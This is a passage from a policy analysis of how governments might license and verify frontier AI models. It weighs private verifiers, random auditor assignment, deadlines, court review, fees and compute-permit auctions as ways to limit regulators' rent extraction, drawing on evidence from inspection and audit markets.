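The government would first set a required result, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It would then license several verifiers that could show their methods achieve this result, and require every developer to hire one. Each verifier would write its own detailed requirements, monitor its clients and fine those that broke the rules. Developers would compare verifiers on price and efficiency, and could switch. If a verifier's clients fell short of the required result, the government could suspend or revoke its licence.

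Hadfield and Clark apply this to the risk that an AI model helps someone make a biological weapon. A government expert group would license companies that do red teaming, which means trying to make a model produce something harmful. To get a licence, a company would have to show that its tests justify "high confidence" that a model would not help terrorists make dangerous toxins. The group would define "high confidence" and make the definition more precise as it learned. Hadfield and Clark hope the chance of profit would draw engineers and investors into inventing better tests.

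In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) proposes voluntary verification. A developer that passed a yearly audit could not be sued for harm that other people caused by misusing its models. It would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly or deceitfully, and it would remain liable for harm from its own use of a model. A developer that didn't sign up could still release its models, but without this protection from lawsuits.

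Ball anticipates that developers might flock to the most lenient verifier, so he proposes that if the government revokes a verifier's licence, every developer that verifier had certified should lose its legal protection. A careful developer would therefore have a reason to avoid a verifier known for approving careless developers.

This safeguard would work only if developers thought revocation fairly likely. Suppose the legal protection is worth $500 million to a developer, and a lenient verifier would save it $100 million in delays and extra safety work. The developer should choose the lenient verifier unless it thinks the chance of revocation is above 20%. The government might also hesitate to revoke a licence if that would punish several developers that had done nothing wrong. Ball calls the penalty a "blunt instrument" and intends it only for serious misconduct.

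### What a choice of verifiers prevents

Under either plan, no single official could keep a finished model off the market by refusing to approve it. If a verifier asked for an extra $20 million, our company, which loses $50 million for each week of delay, could hire another, much as Shleifer and Vishny's applicants could go to another office.

A developer has less protection once a review is under way. If a new verifier would need three weeks to catch up, switching would cost the company in our example $150 million, and the first verifier could demand almost that much to finish the job. A contract that fixed the fee in advance would help. Hadfield and Clark also suggest that governments may need rules to make switching cheaper.

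Ball's plan limits extraction further by letting developers release models without a certificate. Nobody could extract more for a certificate than its legal protection was worth to the developer.

### How competition affected car inspections and credit ratings

But if developers can leave a verifier that overcharges, they can also leave one that is strict, which puts pressure on verifiers to be lenient. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) looked for the effects of this pressure in 28 million emissions tests from 11,423 inspection centres in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so centres could not compete by charging less. Most centres also repaired cars, and an owner whose car failed was 11% less likely to return the following year, so a centre that failed a car risked losing years of repair work.

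After adjusting for each car's model, age, mileage and neighbourhood, Bennett and colleagues found that one more competitor within a fifth of a mile raised a centre's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. On average, 7% of cars failed, so this increase equals roughly one in a hundred of the cars that would otherwise have failed. The first competitor had about three times this effect, and pass rates kept rising up to at least five competitors.

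Bennett and colleagues could not assign competitors at random, so areas with many centres might have differed in other ways. But centres that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, were no more lenient when other centres were nearby. New centres, which needed customers most, responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones.

Competition also had almost no effect on cars built from 2001 onwards. Mechanics could make a faulty car pass by erasing the fault codes in its computer just before the test, but stricter rules made this harder with newer cars. Competition between AI verifiers might similarly do little harm to tests with clear results that are hard to fake, and more harm where a verifier must use judgement.

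New York also used the power that both AI proposals rely on. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits, including at least one at every centre. It revoked 66 licences and suspended another 109. The threat of losing a licence did not eliminate leniency, though leniency might have been worse without these audits.

Competition doesn't always have this effect. Thanassoulis (2022) argues in a theoretical paper that a market with many small firms can avoid misconduct if those firms respond to new competitors by specialising, or if misconduct provokes an emotional reaction. People who test whether AI models can help with biological weapons may well feel more strongly about wrongly passing a model than a mechanic does about wrongly passing a polluting car. But there would probably be only a few AI verifiers, so the result may not apply to them.

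Credit ratings are a closer comparison, because a few agencies judge companies' ability to repay their debts and are usually paid by the companies they rate. Becker and Milbourn studied this market in 2011, after a third agency had entered it. According to Bennett and colleagues' summary of the results, ratings rose and became less accurate. This helped companies that wanted high ratings but harmed investors who relied on them.

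Hadfield and Clark blame the rating agencies' failure before the 2008 financial crisis on a lack of oversight. The agencies had legal protection from liability for their mistakes, and no government body formally supervised them. Verifiers under a serious regulator might therefore do better. But the inspection centres in New York did have a regulator, and competition still made them more lenient.

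### What happened when plants stopped choosing their auditors

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a way to remove this pressure in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, the state's most polluting plants had been required to hire private auditors each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. An audit firm could check the same plant for at most three years in a row, audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, and the regulator could disqualify anyone who filed a false report.

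Plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost around $800. Some auditors had probably not taken all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half continued to hire their own auditors. The researchers randomly assigned the others auditors who were paid a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund. Engineering colleges that never audited these plants then made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's figures matched the colleges' measurements. The most accurate half of auditors earned $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

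To compare the two systems, the researchers also had the colleges recheck a sample of plants that had hired their own auditors.

| | Plant hires the auditor | Random assignment, central payment and rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Particulate readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings that rechecks put just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

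In this table, "just below" means between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. Auditors seem to have favoured this range because a narrow pass drew less attention than an excellent result. The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80% but did not end them.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. They reported higher pollution at plants the researchers had assigned them to than at plants that had hired them, so the reform changed how these firms behaved and didn't just attract more honest ones.

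The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants improved. The size of this effect is uncertain, because a few plants in the comparison group had extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues limited the influence of the highest readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit, so those slightly above it had less to fear from an honest report. Similarly, accurate reports from AI verifiers would change what developers do only if the government acted on them.

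The auditors in Gujarat also had much less power than Hadfield and Clark would give a verifier. They measured pollution, and the state decided whom to punish. The experiment is therefore good evidence for using private testers under a government regulator, but it did not test whether private firms could replace the regulator.

### Which parts of the reform mattered

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and rechecks together, so they could not measure the separate effect of each. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, an auditor would gain from a reputation for leniency even with some rechecks. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee was too low to pay for the measurements. A higher fee alone would not stop a plant from offering a bribe.

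Some separate evidence supports the accuracy bonus. Auditors in the reformed system reported sharply higher pollution at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. But the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else that changed at that point could explain the rise.

Requiring developers to change verifiers every few years, as is often suggested, may not be enough. Gujarat already had such a rule for plants and their auditors when almost a third of readings were false. A plant that has to find a new auditor can still look for a lenient one. The experiment gives more support to taking the choice of auditor away from the plant.

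### The cost of taking away the choice

Random assignment prevents developers from choosing a lenient verifier, but it also prevents them from leaving one that asks for a bribe. Each developer again depends on a single gatekeeper, although a private one.

Duflo and colleagues point out that a fixed fee stops an assigned auditor from openly charging whatever a plant would pay to avoid a bad report. The auditor could still demand money in secret. With $50 million a week at stake, our company might pay a corrupt verifier without complaining, especially if the verifier could find an honest-looking reason to run more tests.

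A developer could have the right to a second review by another randomly chosen verifier. The government would need to see both reports. Otherwise, developers could keep asking for reviews until one happened to go well, as owners of dirty cars did in Mexico City. A second review would take time, so it would offer less protection to a company that was losing money every week.

A verifier could also collect payment by selling other services. In New York, inspection centres could expect leniency to bring them repair work later. An AI verifier might pass a weak model because the developer also bought its security software or consulting. It could also extort developers into buying these services by hinting that reviews go more smoothly for customers.

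Hadfield and Clark's plan may make this conflict worse. They expect verifiers to take over some of the safety training and testing that developers now do themselves. A verifier that had trained a model's safeguards would then have a reason to overlook their flaws when testing them. American law already restricts which other services financial auditors and credit rating agencies can sell to the companies they check. A similar rule for AI verifiers would have to separate training safeguards from testing them.

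### Who authorises the verifiers?

The government still has to decide which companies may become verifiers. If an official licenses only two, and a political ally owns one of them, developers would pay the ally lawful fees without the official having to ask them for anything. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that corruption could distort the competition for licences.

An official could also pressure developers through a verifier they had hired. Under Ball's plan, if a verifier has three clients that each value their legal protection at $500 million, a threat to revoke its licence puts $1.5 billion worth of protection at risk. The verifier might earn only a few million dollars a year, but its clients would have a strong reason to help it satisfy the official. The rule that discourages developers from choosing a lax verifier therefore also makes power over verifiers more valuable.

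Ball tries to limit this power. A commission with several members would decide on licences, and it could consider only whether applicants were technically able to do the work. It could investigate misconduct and revoke licences, but would have no broad power to make rules. These limits would help, although having several members did not keep Michigan's marijuana board honest.

Authorising verifiers is a less dangerous power than approving models. The government would authorise verifiers every few years, usually before anyone knew which models would be waiting for review. An official who wanted something from one developer would have to act through a verifier that also served other developers, which would make the demand harder to target and to hide. But if a verifier had only one client, threatening its licence would be almost the same as threatening the client's model.

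### Five developers and very few testers

Verifiers of frontier developers would typically have only one or two clients. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology examines OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for large developers to hire independent auditors every year. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers and finds no real pool of people qualified to audit them.

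If five developers divided their business among three verifiers, at least one verifier would have at most one client. Losing a client could cost a verifier half or all of its income. Research on credit ratings suggests that this dependence matters. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake.

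Hadfield and Clark accept that a market with only two or three developers may not support enough competing verifiers. They also argue that governments could more easily supervise five or ten verifiers than 1,000 AI companies. This argument is good when applied to AI used in hiring or banking, but much weaker when there are about as many verifiers as developers, since the government could supervise the developers directly with similar effort.

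Central payment could work even with five developers. Each would pay into a fund on a published schedule, and the fund would pay the verifiers, so no verifier would lose income by failing a model. The Gujarat experiment did not test how to finance such a fund, because the researchers raised the money themselves. A government would have to make contributions compulsory, because otherwise a developer could threaten to stop paying after a bad review.

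Random assignment would be less effective with three verifiers than with the dozens of audit firms in Gujarat. A developer could win favor with all three, for instance by offering their staff well-paid jobs. Verifiers would also have to recruit many of their experts from the companies they check. Ball suggests making staff sell their shares in AI companies, keeping people who recently worked in the industry off verifiers' boards, and limiting the proportion of staff who come from that group. If few people are qualified, strict versions of these rules could leave verifiers without enough experts.

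Rechecks should be easier with AI than with factories. A plant's emissions change from day to day, and in Gujarat the typical recheck took place ten days after the audit. A second team could test an exact copy of an AI model, and there are few enough frontier models to recheck every one.

But the threat of losing future work may not be enough to keep a verifier honest. Suppose it makes $4 million a year in profit and expects to operate for another five years. Losing its licence would cost it $20 million. If a second team rechecks one approval in five and always catches a false one, a corrupt approval costs the verifier $4 million on average. Our company would gain $100 million from a two-week head start, so it could pay more than that. Even if the second team rechecked every model, the company could cover the verifier's full $20 million loss and still profit. The developer must therefore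 also have something to lose, such as the right to keep selling the model.

The accuracy bonus would be the hardest part of the reform to copy. Separate measurements of the same chimney's emissions should be similar, but honest verifiers may disagree about how dangerous a model is. If their pay depended on matching a second team's conclusion, they would have a reason to guess it. A bonus would suit narrower questions, such as how often a model gave a forbidden answer to an agreed set of prompts.

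Khan argues that government testers may be quicker to set up and harder to capture than private ones when there are so few developers. Governments usually turn to private assessors when officials have too much work, which is not the case here. Government testers would also be closer to classified information about weapons. They would not depend on developers for income, but relying on government testers alone would give officials back the power to delay a model.

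The government could instead divide the work. A randomly chosen private team, paid from a central fund, would test each model, and a separate government team would recheck the results. Officials would still make the final decision, so this would not replace the government gatekeeper. But if both teams' findings were public, an official who refused a model that both had passed would find it much harder to use safety as a pretext for extracting rents.

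## Which rules limit extraction without weakening the standard?

An official with a good salary has more to lose from taking a bribe. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, worked out how good the salary would have to be. Call the part of an official's pay that exceeds what other employers would offer the premium. An honest official keeps it. An official who takes a bribe loses both the premium and the bribe if caught, which happens with probability p, and otherwise keeps both. As Olken (2017) explains in *Corruption Lecture*, the official stays honest if

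p × premium ≥ (1 − p) × bribe.

Suppose a developer would pay $50 million for an approval and the official has a 10% chance of getting caught. The premium would have to be at least $450 million. No government pays its staff anything like that, even spread over a whole career. A 50% chance of detection would bring the premium down to $50 million. If, in addition, nobody would pay more than $500,000 for the approval, the premium would fall to $500,000, or $50,000 a year for an official who expected to stay ten years. Many governments could afford that.

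### How far pay and audits can go

Becker and Stigler suggested that officials could pay an entry fee equal to the value of their salary premium, so that the high salaries would cost taxpayers nothing overall. Olken points out that large entry fees would tempt the government to dismiss officials without cause. Few AI safety experts could afford a $450 million fee, either.

Evidence from Argentina suggests that higher pay reduces corruption only when monitoring is moderate. In September 1996, Buenos Aires cracked down on corruption in hospital purchasing, and the prices that hospitals paid for identical supplies fell by 14.6%. When monitoring later eased, prices settled at 9.7% below their original level, and hospitals that paid their purchasing officers more bought supplies at lower prices. Pay had made no measurable difference before the crackdown or at its height. Syracuse University's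 *Money and Politics* explains that officials whom nobody monitors keep their salaries whether they steal or not, while officials who are certain to get caught gain nothing from stealing, however little they earn.

Even an audit that is sure to happen may not lead to punishment. Olken told officials in randomly chosen Indonesian villages that government auditors would definitely check their road projects, when the usual chance was about 4%. The share of road spending that went missing fell from about 28% to 19%. Auditors found problems in 90% of the villages, but these were mostly poor record-keeping, which did not prove theft. Officials in the audited villages also gave more of the paid work to their relatives, which the auditors did not check.

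Detection may also depend on colleagues. In one of Olken's examples, the chance of getting caught equals the share of officials who are honest. A $50 million bribe then calls for a premium of about $5.6 million if a tenth of the office is corrupt, and $450 million if nine-tenths is. A new AI regulator would therefore do well to enforce its rules strictly in its first years, because an office that starts honest is easier to keep honest. It should also be careful about whom it hires. In an experiment that Syracuse University describes, 669 Indian students rolled dice and reported their own scores for money. Those with suspiciously high scores were somewhat more likely to want a government job.

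None of this comes close to making a $50 million bribe unattractive, so a government also has to make permission less valuable to sell. This is hard because a rule that protects developers from extortion may also help them collude with officials to get lenient treatment. Søreide and Rose-Ackerman (2017) note that extortion and collusion are often difficult to tell apart in practice.

### A deadline for the decision

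The $10 billion model cost $6 billion to train. Suppose each week of delay costs the developer 1% of the model's value, or $100 million. An official without a deadline can threaten to wait until the model is worthless, and an even split of its value gives the official $5 billion. If approval is automatic after 12 weeks, an official who does nothing can cost the developer at most $1.2 billion, and an even split of that gives the official $0.6 billion. The developer then makes $3.4 billion after paying for training, so it goes ahead.

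The officers on the road in Aceh got about 0.5% of what was at stake. An official with equally little bargaining power could extract $50 million without the deadline and $6 million with it.

The official can extort even less if the review needs some of those weeks anyway. If honest testing takes eight weeks, the developer loses $800 million whether or not it pays a bribe, and the official can only threaten the other four weeks. A deadline limits extortion most when it is barely longer than the testing takes, but honest testers are then most likely to run out of time, and an unsafe model may pass by default.

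OpenAI's June 2026 proposal carries this risk. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, would have to evaluate the most capable models before release. If it missed a legal deadline, the developer could release its model without penalty. Khan objects that such a rule "binds least when capacity is thinnest". More untested models would reach the market when CAISI was busy.

Automatic approval also makes collusion easier. An official can take a bribe from the developer of a dangerous model and let the deadline pass, without signing anything false. A developer can get the same result without a bribe by handing over documents late or submitting several models at once. The law could pause the deadline until the documents arrive, but an official could then keep finding gaps in the paperwork, as Banerjee feared. One compromise would give officials a week to list everything missing and require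 a superior's signature for any later pause.

Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic approval. A government could also send late cases to a court. The table is based on the assumptions that the extension lasts four weeks and that a judge decides within six.

| If officials miss the 12-week deadline | Longest delay | Developer's possible loss ($ billion) | Payment under an even split ($ billion) |
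|---|---|---|---|
| The developer may release the model | 12 weeks | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Officials get one extension, then the developer may release it | 16 weeks | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| The case goes to a court | 18 weeks | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| The application fails | No limit | 10 | 5 |

Treating silence as refusal would be the most cautious choice, but it would let the official extract as much as having no deadline. Court referral raises the payment by $0.3 billion compared with automatic approval, but no model goes on sale without a decision.

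When tests are late, the case should go to a judge automatically, since a developer that will need the same official's approval next year may be afraid to sue. The judge could ask why the tests were late, order officials to finish them by a certain date, or allow a release to a limited group of users in the meantime, but can't work out whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. An official who was holding out for a favour would have to explain the delay in public.

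Whether another six-week wait is worthwhile depends on how much harm the model could do. The wait costs the developer $600 million. If a dangerous model could do $100 billion worth of damage, the wait is worthwhile if it has more than a 0.6% chance of preventing such a release. If the worst plausible damage were $1 billion, the chance would have to be above 60%. Automatic approval therefore seems reasonable for a small update to a model that has already passed, but it looks reckless for a new model whose hacking or biological abilities haven't been fully tested.

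### Published criteria and written reasons

A deadline does not restrict refusals, so on the last day of the twelfth week, an official who can refuse without explanation can still threaten the model's remaining $8.8 billion in earnings.

When regulators publish their criteria, developers know before training what their models will have to pass. Officials who must also give written reasons for a decision commit themselves to a particular test and result. Anyone who compares decisions can then see if an official refused one company's model because of a flaw but approved a competitor's model with the same flaw. The tests can stay secret if publishing them would help attackers. A reviewer with a security clearance could read the full reasons while the public read a shorter version.

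Fixed criteria go out of date, and companies learn to get around them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of laws that cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI's o1-mini almost certainly fell below that line, yet it beat many larger models at mathematics and coding because it spent longer reasoning before it answered. Counting the operations is also difficult. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, or restart a run that failed halfway, and lawmakers would have to decide whether that computing counts. A company could exploit any ambiguity to stay under the limit.

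If officials settle such questions case by case, they regain the discretion that the criteria took away. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate companies, for instance those that spend more than a certain amount on AI research each year. This would make it easier to decide which developers the law covers, but officials would still need some standard for judging what those developers build.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes an index of how fast AI capabilities are advancing, to guide the safeguards on models that developers use internally. The proposal borrows a compromise from the international Basel III banking rules. When regulators decide how much spare capital banks must hold, they have to respond publicly to a published measure of how fast lending is growing relative to the economy, but they make the final decision.

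The same idea, which Mehta calls "guided discretion", could apply to releases. A model that passed every published test would normally go on sale. An official could still refuse it because of a danger the tests had missed, but would have to describe the danger in writing and apply the same reasoning to everyone else's models. A corrupt official might invent a danger, but a court or a competitor could at least check the written reasons.

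A dishonest agency could also rewrite the criteria to suit one applicant. Khan notes that US administrative law normally requires an agency to consult the public and give reasons before it changes a binding rule. Consultation can take months, and a newly discovered danger may require a faster response. The law could let an agency adopt an emergency test immediately, provided that the test applied to every developer and expired after, say, 90 days unless the agency had consulted the public.

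### When officials choose better than a rule

The strongest evidence for discretion comes from an experiment with state pollution inspectors in Gujarat, India. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes how the experiment roughly doubled inspections at a randomly chosen group of plants. The regulator had to assign the extra visits at random rather than use its own judgment, and compliance rose only slightly.

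The extra visits found many plants slightly over the legal limit, but no additional plants at five or ten times the limit. Microeconomic Insights' *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India* explains that officials already knew about many of the worst polluters and visited them often. Half the plants got less than one visit a year, while those officials expected to pollute most might get ten. Officials punished only extreme violations, so an average plant faced little risk of punishment even if inspected daily. Duflo and colleagues estimated that visits the regulator chose for itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits.

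The threefold difference comes from a simulation based on the experiment, and it measures pollution, so it would not show whether any plant had paid to stay off the list. The regulator also had poor information, since it had to judge a year's emissions from a few visits of about half an hour each. Even so, the result is a reason not to make inspections so mechanical that officials can't act on a well-founded suspicion.

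An AI tester who notices something odd in a model's answers should be able to follow it up. The inspectors in Gujarat made good use of the freedom to decide where to look, which is less dangerous than the freedom to decide who passes. A corrupt official could still exploit it, because extra tests take time. If each week of delay costs $100 million, a developer might pay to avoid three weeks of extra tests. An agency could let testers add any test within the 12 weeks, but require a second official to approve more time. Because there are so few frontier models, it could also run the full set of standard tests on every one, so that no developer could pay to avoid scrutiny altogether.

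### Separating the testers from the person who decides

If the official who tests a model also decides whether to approve it, nobody else knows what the tests found. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) analyses this problem using a monopoly, an agency that investigates it, and Congress, which relies on the agency's reports. The agency sometimes finds proof that the monopoly could produce more cheaply than it admits. The agency can't forge this proof, but it can hide it. If the agency hides it, the monopoly keeps extra profit at the public's expense.

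To prevent this, Congress has to reward the agency for reporting the proof by at least as much as the firm could pay for silence. Bribes are awkward to deliver, so putting $1 in the agency's pocket costs the firm somewhat more, say 1 + c dollars. The condition is then

reward ≥ (firm's gain from silence) / (1 + c).

If hiding a test result is worth $50 million to an AI developer, and each dollar the tester receives as a bribe costs the developer $1.25, the developer can offer at most $40 million. The tester would need a $40 million bonus for reporting the result. Laffont and Tirole conclude that it is better to reduce what the firm gains when the agency keeps quiet. In their model, Congress does this by rewarding the firm less for cutting costs. The firm then makes less effort to cut costs, which Congress accepts in exchange for honest reports.

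An AI regulator could reduce the stakes of a test by letting developers repair and resubmit a model that fails. If failing means refusal, hiding the result is worth up to $10 billion to the developer in our example. If failing means four weeks of repairs and another test, hiding it is worth about $400 million. A tester who threatened to invent a failure could also demand less money. But a developer that expects only a short delay may submit a carelessly built model and let the government find its flaws. Some dangerous abilities may also have no reliable repair, so officials would still need the power to refuse approval.

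Separating testing from the licensing decision would also help. If testers sent their results to the developer, the deciding official and an outside auditor at the same time, they could not take payment to conceal a result, and the official could not cite a test the model had passed as the reason for refusing it. The testers should have no power to withhold results, because otherwise the developer would face two offices that could each demand a payment.

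Laffont and Tirole assume that nobody can forge evidence. This is a reasonable assumption for test results that a second team can reproduce, but not for a tester's opinion of how much danger those results indicate, so separation protects measurements better than it protects judgements.

OpenAI's proposal goes further and gives nobody the power to block a release. CAISI would test models and recommend repairs, and the developer would publish the findings and decide for itself. An official who can't block a release has much less to sell, though a developer might still pay for a flattering report. Khan considers this workable for most risks but weakest for catastrophic ones, because a published warning does not stop a release and a later lawsuit does not undo the damage. Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed nearly the opposite, a system modelled on aviation safety in which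 the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

### Court review of a refusal

Suppose an official refuses a safe model on the first day, a court takes 20 weeks to hear the appeal, and the developer has an 80% chance of winning. The developer loses $2 billion through delay if it wins the appeal and the whole $10 billion if it doesn't. On average the refusal costs it $3.6 billion, so if the two sides split that amount evenly, the official gets $1.8 billion.

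If the court decided in six weeks, the average loss would fall to about $2.5 billion. If it still took 20 weeks but the chance of winning rose to 95%, the average loss would fall to $2.4 billion. Both changes together would cut it to about $1.1 billion, slightly less than the loss the official could threaten by delaying the application for 12 weeks.

Published criteria could raise an applicant's chance of winning in court. Laffont and Tirole remark that courts can often punish only clear departures from vague laws. If the law requires a model to be "adequately safe", a judge will rarely be certain that an official was wrong. If it names the tests and requires the official to say which one the model failed, the judge can check whether the official is right.

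Court review also gives officials who dislike losing in court a reason to approve doubtful models. A developer whose model they wrongly refuse will sue, but the people a bad approval may hurt usually don't yet know they are at risk. In a companion paper, *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (1988), Laffont and Tirole consider hearings in which watchdog groups can challenge a proposed rule. The benefit of these hearings depends on how effective the watchdogs are. AI law could similarly let a public advocate with access to the test results appeal against an approval.

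Competitors would be tempted to use that right to delay each other's models. Leaving the model on sale during the appeal would remove most of the temptation, but it would also keep a dangerous model on sale. The rules could let a judge suspend sales if the advocate presented strong evidence of severe harm.

### Fees, favours and later jobs

A fixed fee is the simplest rule to write. The government publishes a charge for each test, based on what the test costs, and the developer pays it in advance whatever the result. The money should go to the treasury or a separate fund, so that the agency does not have to attract applicants to pay its staff. A flat charge burdens small developers more, but a published discount could deal with that.

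The fee achieves little if officials can also ask for something else. A useful ban on side payments would have to cover donations to causes the official favours, promises to build factories, shares in the company and free services. It would also have to cover requests from people outside government who raise money on an official's behalf, since one such fundraiser reportedly asked Nvidia for its ballroom donation. Frontier developers almost always have an application pending or planned, so the ban would in practice be permanent for them. The law could protect companies that promptly report such requests, which would give them a reason to speak up before paying.

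The difficult cases are concessions that do improve safety. In June 2026 Anthropic offered the government a repaired safeguard, staff to help its testers, and computing power for testing and research. Under a ban, officials could still accept the repair because it changes the model they are judging. They could also ask for the computing power needed to test it, if they asked every developer on the same terms, but they would have to buy any research computing at the market price. A strict ban could deprive testers of useful help, especially from engineers who know the model well, so it would need a narrow exception with a public record of what each company provided.

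Officials who own shares in a developer gain when they approve its models and may gain when they delay a competitor's. Requiring them to sell their shares before they start work removes this incentive. The rule sacrifices little safety, although it may put off some recruits from AI companies whose shares are still hard to sell.

Laffont and Tirole thought that firms influenced regulators much more often through hopes of future employment than through cash. They quote a former US assistant secretary of defense, who warned that officers too strict with contractors might damage their chances of a second career. An AI regulator will face strong pressure of this kind because, as Khan points out, it has to hire people who have worked at frontier developers. Khan recommends that officials stay out of cases involving former employers and wait for a period before joining a company they have regulated.

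Such limits also shrink the pool of experts. If an engineer could earn $1 million a year more at an AI company, a two-year wait costs up to $2 million, and the regulator may end up with staff who understand the models less well. Paying officials during the waiting period would help. Laffont and Tirole add that conflict-of-interest laws are very hard to enforce except against flagrant violations. Firms might also switch to bribes, which *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) says economists often regard as substitutes for job offers. The limits might still be worthwhile in that case, since bribes are easier to prosecute than hints about a job. But they work mainly against leniency, because an official who wants a donation for a political ally doesn't need a job offer.

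### Selling and trading compute permits

Most of these rules assume that every safe applicant can get approval. If a government caps the total amount of AI computing, it has to turn some safe applicants away, and whoever chooses between them can charge for approval.

Larsen and colleagues (2026) propose such a cap in "Plan A", the scenario in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* where the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligent AI until 2040. Their proposal, as quoted in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), is to auction permits to build computing capacity, let companies trade them and share the revenue among citizens. That paper points out that such a charge would be harder to evade than a tax on existing chips, because companies would have to pay before they built anything.

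Suppose seven developers want five permits. The five that value a permit most would each pay between $2 billion and $4 billion, and the sixth would pay $1 billion. An official who gave the permits away could demand up to $4 billion in return for one. In a sealed-bid auction where all winners pay the highest losing bid, each pays $1 billion, the treasury gets $5 billion, and the official only has to open the bids. Allowing developers to trade permits weakens the official further, because a developer that misses out can try to buy from any of the winners.

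Governments may prefer to give permits away. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes tradable permits for the computing that companies use to run their models, and reviews how existing carbon markets distribute permits. Many leading carbon markets, including those in the EU, China and California, give out permits for free so that companies don't move elsewhere. Under "grandfathering", a company gets free permits for a fixed fraction of its past emissions. If AI permits worked this way at 90%, an incumbent that had used 1,000 units of computing would get permits for 900, and a newcomer would get none.

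The more common method gives each company permits according to its output and a standard level of efficiency, adjusted by an "assistance factor". A government can set this factor at 1 for everyone or vary it by company, for example to reward clean energy. For a company with $3 billion worth of permits, raising the factor from 1 to 1.1 is worth $300 million, so an official who controlled the factor could sell the increase. A uniform factor or an auction would leave much less room for this.

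An auction gives compute permits to the developers with the most money, who may not be the safest, so a permit can't replace a review of the finished model. An incumbent might also buy extra permits to keep them from a rival. Capping each company's holdings and setting an expiry date for unused permits would make that harder.

Someone must also set the cap, and every increase is worth money to the companies and, in an auction, to the treasury. Fixing the cap several years ahead would leave officials less to bargain with, but it would prevent them from tightening it quickly if AI became more dangerous than they expected. An emergency power to cut every holder's permits by the same percentage would be safer than a power to cancel one company's. The system could also spread well beyond a few developers. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*,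 if production of consumer chips were heading for about twice its current level, Plan A might bring them under the cap or require a redesign that made them useless for AI training.

### What each rule costs in safety

| Rule | Abuse it limits | Safety risk it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Refusals on invented grounds | Developers train models to pass the tests, and new dangers fall outside them |
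| Written reasons | Favouring one company over another | Officials avoid refusals that are justified but hard to explain |
| Deadline with automatic approval | Demands for payment to end a delay | An unsafe model passes because testers ran out of time or took a bribe to let the deadline pass |
| Deadline with referral to a court | The same demands, slightly less effectively | A judge without technical knowledge allows a dangerous release |
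| Fixed fees and a ban on side payments | Charges based on what the applicant can afford, and favours unrelated to safety | Testers lose voluntary help from developers |
| Repair and retest instead of refusal | Bribes to hide a failed test, and threats to invent one | Developers submit careless models |
| Separate testers and deciders | Hidden or invented test results | The person who decides may misunderstand the findings |
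| Fast court review | Threats of unjustified refusal | Officials approve doubtful models to avoid lawsuits |
| Limits on shares and later jobs | Leniency towards a future employer or an official's own investment | The agency can't recruit enough experts |
| Auctions and trading of compute permits | Sale of scarce permits by officials | Permits go to the richest developers, and a fixed cap is slow to tighten |

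## How do current laws and bills measure up?

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI, but none had become law. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) found that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block a dangerous one. Commerce also licenses Nvidia's chips and took Anthropic's Fable off the market in June.

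The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July with two more members from each party. The House sent it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Trahan has since published a revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, Targeted News Service reported. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy. They had published an outline on 19 November (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

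Bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, but Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill must still survive a presidential veto, which takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override. The president, whose officials already clear models informally, will therefore have a say over any clause that limits what those officials can do.

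The July text of the FRONTIER Act is the most detailed. The table marks answers taken from it, because Trahan's revision may differ. A dash means Hashim and colleagues' comparison does not cover the point.

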